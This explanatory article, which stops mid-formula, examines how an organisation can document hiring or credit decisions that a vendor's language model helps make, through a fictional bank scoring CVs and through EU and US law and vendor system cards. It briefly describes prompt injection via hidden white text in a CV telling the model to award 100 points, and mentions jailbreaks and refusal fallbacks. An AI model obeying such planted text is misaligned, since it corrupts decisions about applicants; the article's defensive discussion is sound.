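# Documenting how decisions are reached when the reasoning happens inside a vendor's AI model

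## What does it mean to document a decision that a vendor's model helped to make?

Employers, banks, insurers and public bodies increasingly use large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies to the text they are given, to help make decisions about people. Most pay a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to use its model, and send it each case over the internet. Documenting such a decision means recording how the organisation reached it, accurately enough that the person affected or an auditor can check the account.

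Decisions made by software that follows written rules are easy to document in principle, because a reviewer with enough time can trace an input through every branch to the output. According to *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, a language model instead converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them across dozens of layers with billions of parameters. Its output is also partly random, so the same input often produces slightly different answers.

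The vendor is the company that trains the model or serves it to customers. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support its decisions. The European Union's AI Act calls the maker of such a model the provider of a general-purpose AI model, and a company that builds the model into its own AI system a downstream provider. One organisation can be both a downstream provider and a deployer. The deployer has to document its decision logic, meaning the steps, criteria and weightings by which an input leads to a decision, including the parts that people or ordinary software carry out.

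### A fictional bank

A fictional bank advertises for a credit analyst and receives several hundred CVs. For each CV, its software sends a vendor's model a prompt, which is a set of instructions in ordinary language. The prompt contains the job description, the bank's criteria, the text of the CV and a request for a score from 0 to 100. Applicants who score 70 or more go on to a recruiter, who reads the CV and decides whether to interview them. Everyone else gets a rejection email. One applicant scored 64 and wants to know why.

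In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) drew up a compliance checklist with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo for a recruitment system that relies on another company's model. They divide CV screening into five stages: extracting the facts from the CV, turning them into a numerical representation, scoring, drawing up a shortlist, and the final human decision. A language model can do the first three in a single call, which is convenient for the bank but leaves no intermediate results for anyone to inspect.

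### What passes between the bank and the vendor

The bank's software sends requests to the vendor's model and receives replies through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for such exchanges. The bank has everything on its own side of the exchange: the prompt, the CV, the settings it chose and the time of the call.

The reply contains little besides the answer. A sample in Anthropic's API documentation has the answer's text, a message identifier, the model's name, the reason the output stopped, and counts of the word parts in the input and output. Some vendors return a little more on request. OpenAI lets customers ask for log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the word parts in its answer. If "64" came back with a log probability of −0.4, the model had given that output a probability of about 0.67. The bank would learn that 64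 was the likely answer, but not what made it likely.

Before they answer, many models also write out some working, called reasoning text or the chain of thought. The same OpenAI interface can return this working in encrypted form, so that a later call can carry on from it without OpenAI storing it. The bank would then hold a copy of the working but be unable to read it.

The model's weights (the numbers set by training), the training data, and the serving infrastructure (the software that routes and filters requests and picks the output words) all sit behind the API. Callers can sometimes see part of this layer. Anthropic runs automatic safety checks on requests to many of its models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a request that fails a check gets a normal reply with "refusal" as the stop reason and a category naming the policy area. The caller can arrange for another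 model to answer within the same request. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, supports this option and logs which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. A CV from someone who tests bank security by breaking in could conceivably trigger such a check, and if a fallback were set up, a careless deployer could miss that the score came from a different model than the one it requested. What callers can see depends on the vendor. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic made notices of refusals and rerouting on its Fable model visible to users only after releasing the model.

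### Who did which part

The bank sends an applicant to the recruiter if their score *s* is at least 70 and rejects them otherwise. The score is *s* = *M*(*p*, *j*, *c*), where *p* is the bank's instructions, *j* the job description, *c* the CV, and *M* everything that happens on the vendor's side, including chance. The bank knows *p*, *j*, *c* and the threshold of 70 exactly, because it wrote or received them. It learns *s* only after calling *M*, and it has no access to *M* beyond these results.

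| Part of the decision logic | What the bank knows by design | What the bank can only observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bank's own rules | The criteria, the wording of the prompt, the threshold of 70 and the code that applies it | Whether people who meet the criteria turn out to be good analysts |
| The vendor's model | Which model it asked for, and with what settings | The score of 64, and the pattern of scores over many CVs |
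| The recruiter | The guidance to recruiters, and the rule that they see only CVs scoring 70 or more | What the recruiter made of each CV |

A deployer is most likely to fool itself about the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "Give more weight to experience than to education". The bank knows by design that it sent this instruction, but it can learn whether the model's scores follow it only by observation, as with the score itself. If the bank tells applicants "we weigh experience more heavily than education", it is presenting an instruction as a finding, and it may be wrong.

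The threshold, however, is entirely the bank's, and so is the choice to use a model at all, which the bank presumably had reasons for making. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, a paper from July 2026, sets a demanding default for that choice, which is to leave an opaque system out, other things being equal, unless it clearly improves outcomes, streamlines the process or saves inputs. Whether or not the bank accepts this default, it can document its decision in full, because the vendor holds no part of it.

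The recruiter did nothing in the case of the applicant who scored 64, because the bank designed the process so that nobody would read the CV. An account that mentions "human review" without adding that it begins at a score of 70 would mislead this applicant into thinking that someone had read their CV.

The order of the steps also matters. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) includes a study of recruitment at a large public organisation, based on internal guidelines and ten interviews with recruiters, managers and technical staff. The paper maps what information people had at each decision point and concludes that changing the sequence changes the available evidence, and with it the decision logic. If the fictional bank had its recruiter read every CV first and use the model only for the doubtful ones, the decisions would rest on different evidence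 even if the criteria and threshold stayed word for word the same.

### Four things people call an explanation

When the applicant asks for an explanation, the bank could answer any of at least four questions, and a good answer to one can be mistaken for an answer to another.

Documentation could describe how the system works in general: a language model scores each CV against the job description, and recruiters read those that score 70 or more. This description is the same for every applicant. The bank can supply most of it from its own files and relies on what the vendor has published about the model for the rest.

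It could try to state what about this CV led to an output of 64 and not 75. Most applicants probably want to know this when they ask why, and it concerns the part of the decision logic that the bank can only observe.

The bank could defend the decision as justified because the applicant lacks something the job requires. But a decision can be justified for reasons that did not cause it. The applicant may really lack the required qualification while the low score came from an odd page layout that garbled the text of the CV. The rejection is then defensible, though the process was faulty. The reverse can also happen, when the model applies the bank's criteria exactly as written but the criteria are bad. A recruiter or a language model can easily write a plausible justification after the fact, so having one is no evidence of what caused the decision.

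Finally, the bank could produce a record of what happened: the software sent this prompt and this CV to this model at this time, the model returned 64, the software compared that with 70, and the email went out. Such a record can be complete and correct without explaining why the model returned 64. Unlike the other three, it cannot be reconstructed later if the bank failed to keep it. What the record must contain is a separate research question. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines what a decision record must preserve when an unsettled claim turns into an operative status, and a 64 that becomes "rejected" fits that description.

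Debevoise instead divides explainability into five kinds, none of which covers whether the decision was right. Process explainability covers how work is shared between people and AI, design explainability covers the model's purpose and features, and data explainability covers the data behind it. Model explainability means understanding the inner mechanisms that produced a specific output, while rationale explainability means knowing only which factors weighed most.

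Debevoise argues that organisations can already explain most decisions made with generative AI as well as anyone expects people to explain their own. People can say which data they considered, who took part and which factors weighed most, but neither a loan officer nor a hiring committee can list every influence on a refusal with its exact weight. The firm imagines a tool that scores CVs from 1 to 10 and can identify the two factors that counted most, and asks whether this differs from what one could expect of a human reviewer.

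The comparison is fair as far as detail goes, but it assumes that the two factors are the true ones. The same article warns that a language model asked for its reasons will almost certainly give an inaccurate answer. The argument therefore works only for a deployer that has some other way of finding out which factors mattered, and the bank in the example has only a score and a stop reason.

### Why the weights would not settle it

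If the vendor gave the bank the model's weights, the bank could run the applicant's CV through the model again and record every calculation that produced the score of 64. In one sense, that record would contain the whole cause of the score. But it would consist of billions of numbers, none of them labelled "experience" or "gap in employment".

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to translate such numbers into mechanisms a person can follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists its obstacles. Explanations are often incomplete, since a researcher may find a real causal pathway and still not know whether it was sufficient or worked together with others. The methods also scale poorly. Most current techniques for tracing a computation explain a single word part of output, and behaviour that unfolds over many word parts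 remains hard to trace. This limit matters less when the model gives the bank only a score, which is a word part or two. If the model writes a page of reasoning first, however, the score depends on that page, which the techniques handle badly.

Simpler methods rank the parts of an input by their influence on the output, but Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. The best results also come from far smaller systems than the bank would use. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests, and there is a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining reasoning in a current model.

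Even with access to the model, the question "Why 64?" is incomplete until someone specifies a comparison. The answer may differ depending on whether the comparison is with an applicant who scored 75 or with the same CV plus two more years of experience. The weights don't determine which comparison to use, so somebody has to choose one and then test it.

Vendors are in much the same position with their own models. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, whose main long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, has shifted substantially towards nearer-term safety work. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so even a vendor that reads all the reasoning text sees less of the process than before. A year earlier,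 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata took a more optimistic view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. His working hypothesis is that most individual neurons, the basic units of a network, are readable even in models with trillions of parameters, and that researchers misread early evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. The dispute changes little for the bank at present. Even if Cammarata is right, a readable neuron is only one component,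 and explaining the 64 requires an account of how a great many neurons combined on one particular CV.

### Secrecy and ignorance

The vendor cannot see some of what is hidden from the bank, and it withholds the rest. *How the machine thinks*, Burrell's 2016 article on systems such as credit scoring and spam filters, distinguishes three kinds of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy (most people cannot read code), and the opacity that comes from machine learning at scale. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), Burrell separated them because each calls for a different remedy.

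Most of the bank's gaps can be roughly sorted by whether the vendor could fill them if it wanted to. The vendor could say what the filters do, which model served the request and what the reasoning text contained, and it could say a good deal about the training data. These are commercial secrets, or at least commercial choices, and law or a contract could change them. The AI Act already requires vendors to prepare fuller documentation for regulators than for downstream providers, as Punzi and colleagues point out, so some of the missing information exists in writing. But the vendor does not know why this CV received 64, so no contract clause could make it provide the answer.

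When the bank records that it cannot explain part of a decision, it matters whether the vendor does not disclose the reason or nobody currently knows it. Blaming the technology when the vendor is withholding information excuses the vendor. If the bank instead blames the vendor for the limits of the science, it implies that a better contract would produce the reason.

Hosting the model oneself comes closest to an experiment that separates the two. *Our Own Jev* (2026) describes a team that needed an automatic judge to grade recorded sessions. It decided against a hosted service, partly to keep the data inside the organisation and partly because a vendor can replace the newest version of a hosted model while customers are relying on it, which could leave the team with scores it could not reproduce. With its own copy, the team could fix the model, the exact weights and the serving software.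 Punzi and colleagues list extra evidence that a developer can collect when the model is open, such as analyses of which features matter and tests for changes in behaviour after an update, but they find that "algorithmic inaccessibility" remains even then. A bank that moved its CV screening to a model on its own machines could identify the model that produced the 64 and rerun it as often as it liked, but it would still have to work out why the model gave that number.

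## What does the law require a deployer to explain?

What the bank must explain to its rejected applicant depends on where it operates and what it was deciding. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act both give people a claim to an explanation, and both can cover hiring. In the United States, the strictest federal duty to give reasons applies to credit, so a bank must explain more to someone it refuses a loan than to someone it refuses an interview.

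### A phone contract for ten euros a month

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, paragraph 1(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must provide this information at least for the decisions that Article 22 covers, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Only a recital, a passage in the law's preamble, mentions an explanation of the decision itself, and scholars argued for years over whether the GDPR created a right to one.

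The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of significant automated decisions about them. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer (CK in the judgment) a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. It had told CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". When she tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council found that the agency had done enough, although it had given her no further information.

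The Vienna court that heard CK's next appeal noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the agency had actually profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month. It appointed an expert, who listed the minimum the agency had to disclose: the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

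The Court of Justice answered that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using the person's data to reach a specific result. Neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because the person could not make use of either. Quoting guidelines from European data protection authorities, the Court added that the controller does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. But the controller cannot avoid explaining the processing by claiming it is too complex. The Court suggested that in a profiling case like CK's, a national court could accept an account of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

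The Court ruled that if a controller believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, its own or someone else's, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide in advance the result of a balancing that must be done case by case.

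### What the judgment would mean for the bank

Nobody read the CV of the applicant who scored 64, so the rejection rested solely on automated processing. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. An applicant whom the recruiter rejected after a score of 82 has a weaker claim under Article 22, although under the Court's earlier SCHUFA judgment, some scores count as decisions in themselves.

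The hardest part of the judgment for the bank is the requirement to explain the principles "actually" applied. The Court required Dun & Bradstreet to explain the difference between the result it had reported, supposedly from equal weighting, and the result of its actual profiling. The bank would risk a similar discrepancy if it presented its instruction to favour experience over education as a principle the model had applied.

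The bank can describe the procedure without the vendor's help. The judgment also requires that the person understand which personal data went into the decision. The bank can easily name the data, but the answer is not very informative because it sent the whole CV. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty more broadly, as covering which data the controller used "and how they have been used". The press release is not binding, but the phrase fits the "principles" in the ruling itself, and telling the person that the model received the whole CV does not explain those principles.

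To find the principles, the bank would have to change parts of the CV and see how the score moved. It can do this through the ordinary API without the vendor's help. However, the Court had in mind a credit profile built from factors such as date of birth, address and sex, which can be varied one at a time. A CV is free text, so someone has to decide what counts as a variation, and one edit can change several things at once. For example, removing a job also opens a gap in employment.

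The trade-secret procedure works only if the controller has the secret information, as Dun & Bradstreet had its formula. The bank cannot give a court the vendor's filter settings or the text of the model's reasoning if it never received them. The GDPR does, however, let the data protection authority demand information from both the controller and its processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. A vendor that scores CVs for a bank will often be a processor. The authority could use this power to learn which model served the request and what the filters did, but not the reason for the score of 64.

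### Explanations under the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person can ask the deployer for a "clear and meaningful" account of the part that the AI system played in reaching a decision, and of the decision's "main elements". The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, but it need not be fully automated. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, points out that the annex includes systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates.

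How much the decision must depend on the system is open to argument. A recital refers to decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that legislators would not have passed an article that added nothing to the GDPR, so Article 86 must cover any use that is by its nature capable of materially influencing the result. On their reading, the applicant who scored 82 could ask for an explanation if the recruiter saw the score while deciding, whereas under the recital's wording it would depend on how heavily the recruiter relied on the score.

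The applicant who scored 64 may need Article 86 less, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, reads this to mean that the GDPR comes first where it applies. The paper also argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the reading of Article 86, since both concern a right to a meaningful explanation. BEUC says the explanation must give people enough information to recognise a breach of their rights, such as a failure to tell them AI was used or human oversight that was only nominal.

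The Act does not define "main elements". The bank could take them to be the score, the threshold of 70 and the fact that nobody read the CV, all of which it knows. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its case, finds that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and argues for a broad reading of "explanation" under the heading of "justifiable AI". That reading would suit a deployer with an opaque model, but it fits poorly with the recital's aim of giving people a basis for exercising their rights, since an applicant whose CV the software had garbled would never find out. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 86.

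Article 26 adds duties that the deployer can mostly carry out alone. It must tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using one in the workplace. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Wendehorst and Dorffner stress that the notice to people affected by decisions is linked to Article 86, since someone who does not know that a model scored their CV has little reason to ask about its role.

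Under Article 13 of the Act, deployers should get help from the provider. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that deployers can interpret its output, and must supply instructions covering its capabilities, its limits and, where applicable, information relevant to explaining its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers accompany explanations with standard cards, which deployers could use to prepare their answers under Article 86.

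A bank that bought a finished CV-screening product could rely on this chain. The fictional bank, however, wrote its own prompt and software around a general-purpose model and used the result in its own hiring, which most likely makes it the provider of the high-risk system as well as the deployer. Article 13 would then require it to write the instructions that it follows as deployer. The vendor supplies a component, and its duties come mainly from Article 53, on general-purpose models, and from the contract it signs with the bank under Article 25(4).

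### When Article 86 applies

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment does not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms, and Article 86 appears to have applied since then.

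Article 86 may not apply yet, because it covers "high-risk" systems and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), has been postponed. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It makes the Act apply to operators of high-risk systems that entered the market or service before the new date only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every private company's Annex III system now in use from everything in the Act except the prohibited practices, including Article 86, since all of these systems predate December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the exemption more narrowly, as relief from the high-risk obligations, in which case Article 86 would still apply. Critics in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI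 Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* object to the gap that Article 111 opens regardless of this uncertainty.

So a bank that started screening CVs this autumn either has owed explanations under Article 86 from the first day or will owe none until it significantly changes its system after 2 December 2027. It is unclear from the text whether the vendor replacing the underlying model would count as such a change. The GDPR applies in the meantime, which matters more for the applicant who scored 64 than for the one the recruiter turned down.

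### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that turns down an applicant to give the specific, principal reasons or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Regulation B expressly rules out answering that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, so if the fictional bank used its model for loans, "you scored 64 and we require 70" would break the rule.

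The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to be specific and to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may give "length of employment" as a reason even if the applicant cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

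The commentary offers a method for choosing the reasons that suits traditional scorecards, which award points for each factor and add them up. The lender takes the applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, works out their average points on each factor, and reports the factors on which the rejected applicant fell furthest below those averages. This gives the lender a comparison group, which the bank needs for any explanation of a score of 64. But the method requires points for each factor, and the bank's model returns only a single number.

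The bank could ask the model for separate scores on experience, education and so on, but if the model also produced the total, the bank would have no proof that the model had calculated it from those scores. If the bank's own software combined the scores using fixed weights, the bank would know exactly how much each one contributed. It would still not know why the model gave a particular score, but "length of employment" might then be an accurate reason under Regulation B.

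The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed opaque models in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not release them from giving specific reasons. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022), this held even if the lender could not accurately identify those reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) told lenders not to tick a reason on the bureau's sample form when none of the listed reasons reflects the real one.

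Neither circular is in force. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, among nearly 70 guidance documents it revoked that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in April 2026. A lender still has to give its actual principal reasons, because the statute, Regulation B and the commentary do not depend on the circulars. But it no longer has a current statement from the bureau about what this means when nobody can read the model.

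These rules cover credit, so they don't help the job applicant. On the same day, the bureau withdrew a third circular, from 2024, that had applied the Fair Credit Reporting Act to background dossiers and algorithmic scores that employers buy from other companies. That Act also remains in force, but an applicant would first have to show that a score from a general-purpose model, produced on the bank's own instructions, counts as a consumer report.

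### What bank supervisors expect

American bank supervisors have long expected banks to understand the models they use, including those they buy. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but its principles still apply to bought models. It recommends that banks understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and keep comparing its output with real outcomes.

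The fictional bank could do the comparison itself by checking whether the analysts it hired performed well, though it would learn nothing about the people it rejected. It would depend on the vendor for the development data. But a footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving their control to each bank's own risk practices. The guidance also sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

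Supervisors have since started to fill this gap. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. Later that year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence", its term for AI, with sections on vendor risk, documentation and transparency. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, but is not limited to them. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, had published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

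All of this concerns what a bank should be able to show an examiner. Having a thorough file on its vendor's model doesn't by itself require the bank to give a rejected applicant an explanation.

### State rules in California and Colorado

California comes closest to the GDPR. Its privacy regulations on automated decision-making took effect in January 2026, and businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, including hiring, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A person can then ask for the purpose of the technology, the outcome, and enough about its logic to understand how it processed their information to produce an output about them. The rules apply where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human judgment, as it did for the applicant who scored 64. Unlike the EU, California lets the business leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a court. Separate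 state rules on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep automated-decision data for at least four years.

Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, went further than the EU's Article 86. It required a deployer that made an adverse decision on matters such as employment or lending to disclose the principal reasons, how and to what degree the AI system contributed, and the types and sources of data the system processed. In 2025 the legislature postponed the act's effective date from February to 30 June 2026. The legislature may change the act again, so a deployer should check the current text before relying on the 2024 wording.

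### Main elements and actual reasons

These laws set different tests, and the vendor's silence matters more for some than for others.

| Rule | What the person can ask for | Could the bank supply it without the vendor? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Actual reasons, as the procedure and principles really applied | The procedure, yes; the principles, only by testing the model |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements, and the role of the AI system | Yes, unless courts read "main elements" to include what drove the score |
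| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system is in use | Yes |
| Regulation B (credit only) | Actual reasons, limited to the principal ones | Only by testing the model, or by moving the final scoring into its own software |
| Federal model-risk guidance | Nothing; it concerns the bank and its examiners | Not applicable |
| California privacy regulations | The logic behind the output, and the outcome | The outcome, yes; the logic, in part |
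| Colorado's act as passed in 2024 | Actual reasons, and how far the AI system contributed | The system's role, yes; the reasons, only by testing the model |

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant: "A language model compared your CV with the job description and gave it 64 out of 100. We pass on only CVs that score 70 or more, so no recruiter read yours." The bank could write this accurately without any information from the vendor. The letter probably satisfies Article 86 on a narrow reading. A similar letter to a refused borrower would fail Regulation B, which does not accept a missed score as a reason. Under the GDPR, the letter explains the procedure but leaves out the principles.

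Adding "because you have too little experience in credit analysis" would make the letter worse if the bank has not tested whether experience affected the score. The letter would appear to satisfy the laws that require actual reasons, but the reason it gave might be false. Dun & Bradstreet was in this position when it told a woman who had been refused a €10 contract that her credit standing was very good.

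## What do model cards and system cards say about how a decision is reached?

To find the principles behind its scores, the bank can start with the documents the vendor publishes about the model, which it can read for free and without negotiating. The two main kinds are model cards and system cards. A model card is a short description of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, usually released with the model, on how the model and its safeguards behaved in the vendor's tests.

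### The original model card

Model cards began as a response to commercial systems that failed some groups of people without the buyers knowing. Face recognition products, for example, were already in use when it came to light that they made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with each trained model, with separate test results for different groups and for combinations such as older women. They suggested nine sections, and the last column below shows what the fictional bank would want from each.

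| Section | What it should contain | What the bank would look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, training methods, licence, contact | Whether the card describes the version the bank calls |
| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope | Whether the developer foresaw or ruled out scoring people |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Applicants' sex, age and origin; the language and layout of CVs |
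| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, how the developer estimated uncertainty | Measures that suit a score from 0 to 100 |
| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how it prepared them | Anything that resembles a CV |
| Training data | The same detail if possible, otherwise at least how groups are distributed | Which kinds of career the data covers well |
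| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | Gaps in scores between groups |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations, especially fraught uses | Warnings about employment decisions |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and further tests to run | Tests the bank should run itself |

The paper includes two example cards. One is for a model that detects smiles in photographs. When this model labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, and a buyer could learn this from the card before using the model. The other is for a model that scores how offensive a comment is. According to its card, the developers did not intend it for fully automated moderation or for judging specific individuals. If the bank found that warning on its own model's card, it would have a good reason not to let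 the model reject people whose CVs nobody reads.

### From two pages to 319

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages, according to a review titled *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The original model cards were shorter and helped a buyer judge how well a model does a particular job for different people. A system card mostly reports what the vendor found when it checked whether the model was safe to release. A review of a later card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, describes system cards as covering a model's safety, its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and its welfare (whether the model itself has interests that matter).

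*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through Anthropic's November 2026 card. The card's main chapters cover the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (its rules for handling severe risks), cyberattacks, harmful requests, and the model's safety when it works as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Model welfare has its own assessment.

One card can also describe more than one product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a customer reading a test result has to check which configuration Anthropic tested.

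Cards also change after publication. The change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists corrections made two days after its release to the names on several figures and to the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test. These corrections are small, but a bank that cites a card in its files should note the date of the version it read. Even an accurate card describes the model as the vendor tested it, and may no longer be accurate once the vendor updates the model.

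### Reading a current card with a CV in hand

Suppose the bank uses Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model, dated 22 September, opens with a summary of the tests, and much of that summary is unrelated to hiring. Anthropic reports that the model can help with known chemical and biological weapons but not new ones, and that it is still far from replacing the company's own researchers.

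The card also reports an outside test by the evaluation organisation METR (2026), which had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks to examine whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, and METR drafted the text, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off. The test makes the card more credible on AI research, but METR did not assess the model's alignment, and its findings have no bearing on how the model reads a CV.

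The bias tests are the most obviously relevant to the bank. Anthropic reports that on its standard evaluations of "bias and integrity", among other things, Opus 5.5 performed much like Claude Opus 5, and that it was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. This tells a customer upgrading from Opus 5 that Anthropic saw no great change, but a bank that has used neither model still needs to know how biased Opus 5 was, and on what kind of task. Answering political questions even-handedly is also different from treating two applicants alike when one of them used to work for a political party.

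Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a document for a model to follow. A job applicant could do this by adding a line of white text to a CV that tells the model to award 100 points. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test that Anthropic reports, but Anthropic adds that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. The bank should record this as a known weakness and check CVs for hidden text.

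The safeguards affect the bank too. Anthropic writes in the card that it has temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) while it works to reduce false alarms. The bank therefore has a reason to count refused requests, which a security tester's CV might cause, and to send the CVs involved to a person.

Results can also come from a different configuration than the one customers use. Anthropic ran its agent tests of Opus 5.5 without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The bank doesn't use the model as an agent, but any figure it wants to quote may also come from a configuration different from its own.

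Some cards give a hallucination rate, which is how often a model states something false as if it were true. Vendors often measure this by asking factual questions that the model has to answer from memory. The bank's model works from the CV it is given, and the bank needs to know how often it misreads one, for instance by counting an internship as a permanent job. A model that rarely gets facts wrong from memory may still make this kind of mistake.

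OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a rival model, adds a general limit to its alignment results in a change log entry of 9 September: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Screening CVs for a credit analyst's job with the bank's own prompt is a different setting from those tested.

### Why a test average cannot explain a 64

Even a card with a perfect test of CV scoring would not tell the rejected applicant why they got 64. Suppose a vendor took 1,000 CVs, scored each one twice with only the applicant's name changed, and published the average difference:

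*D* = (1/*N*) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ′)

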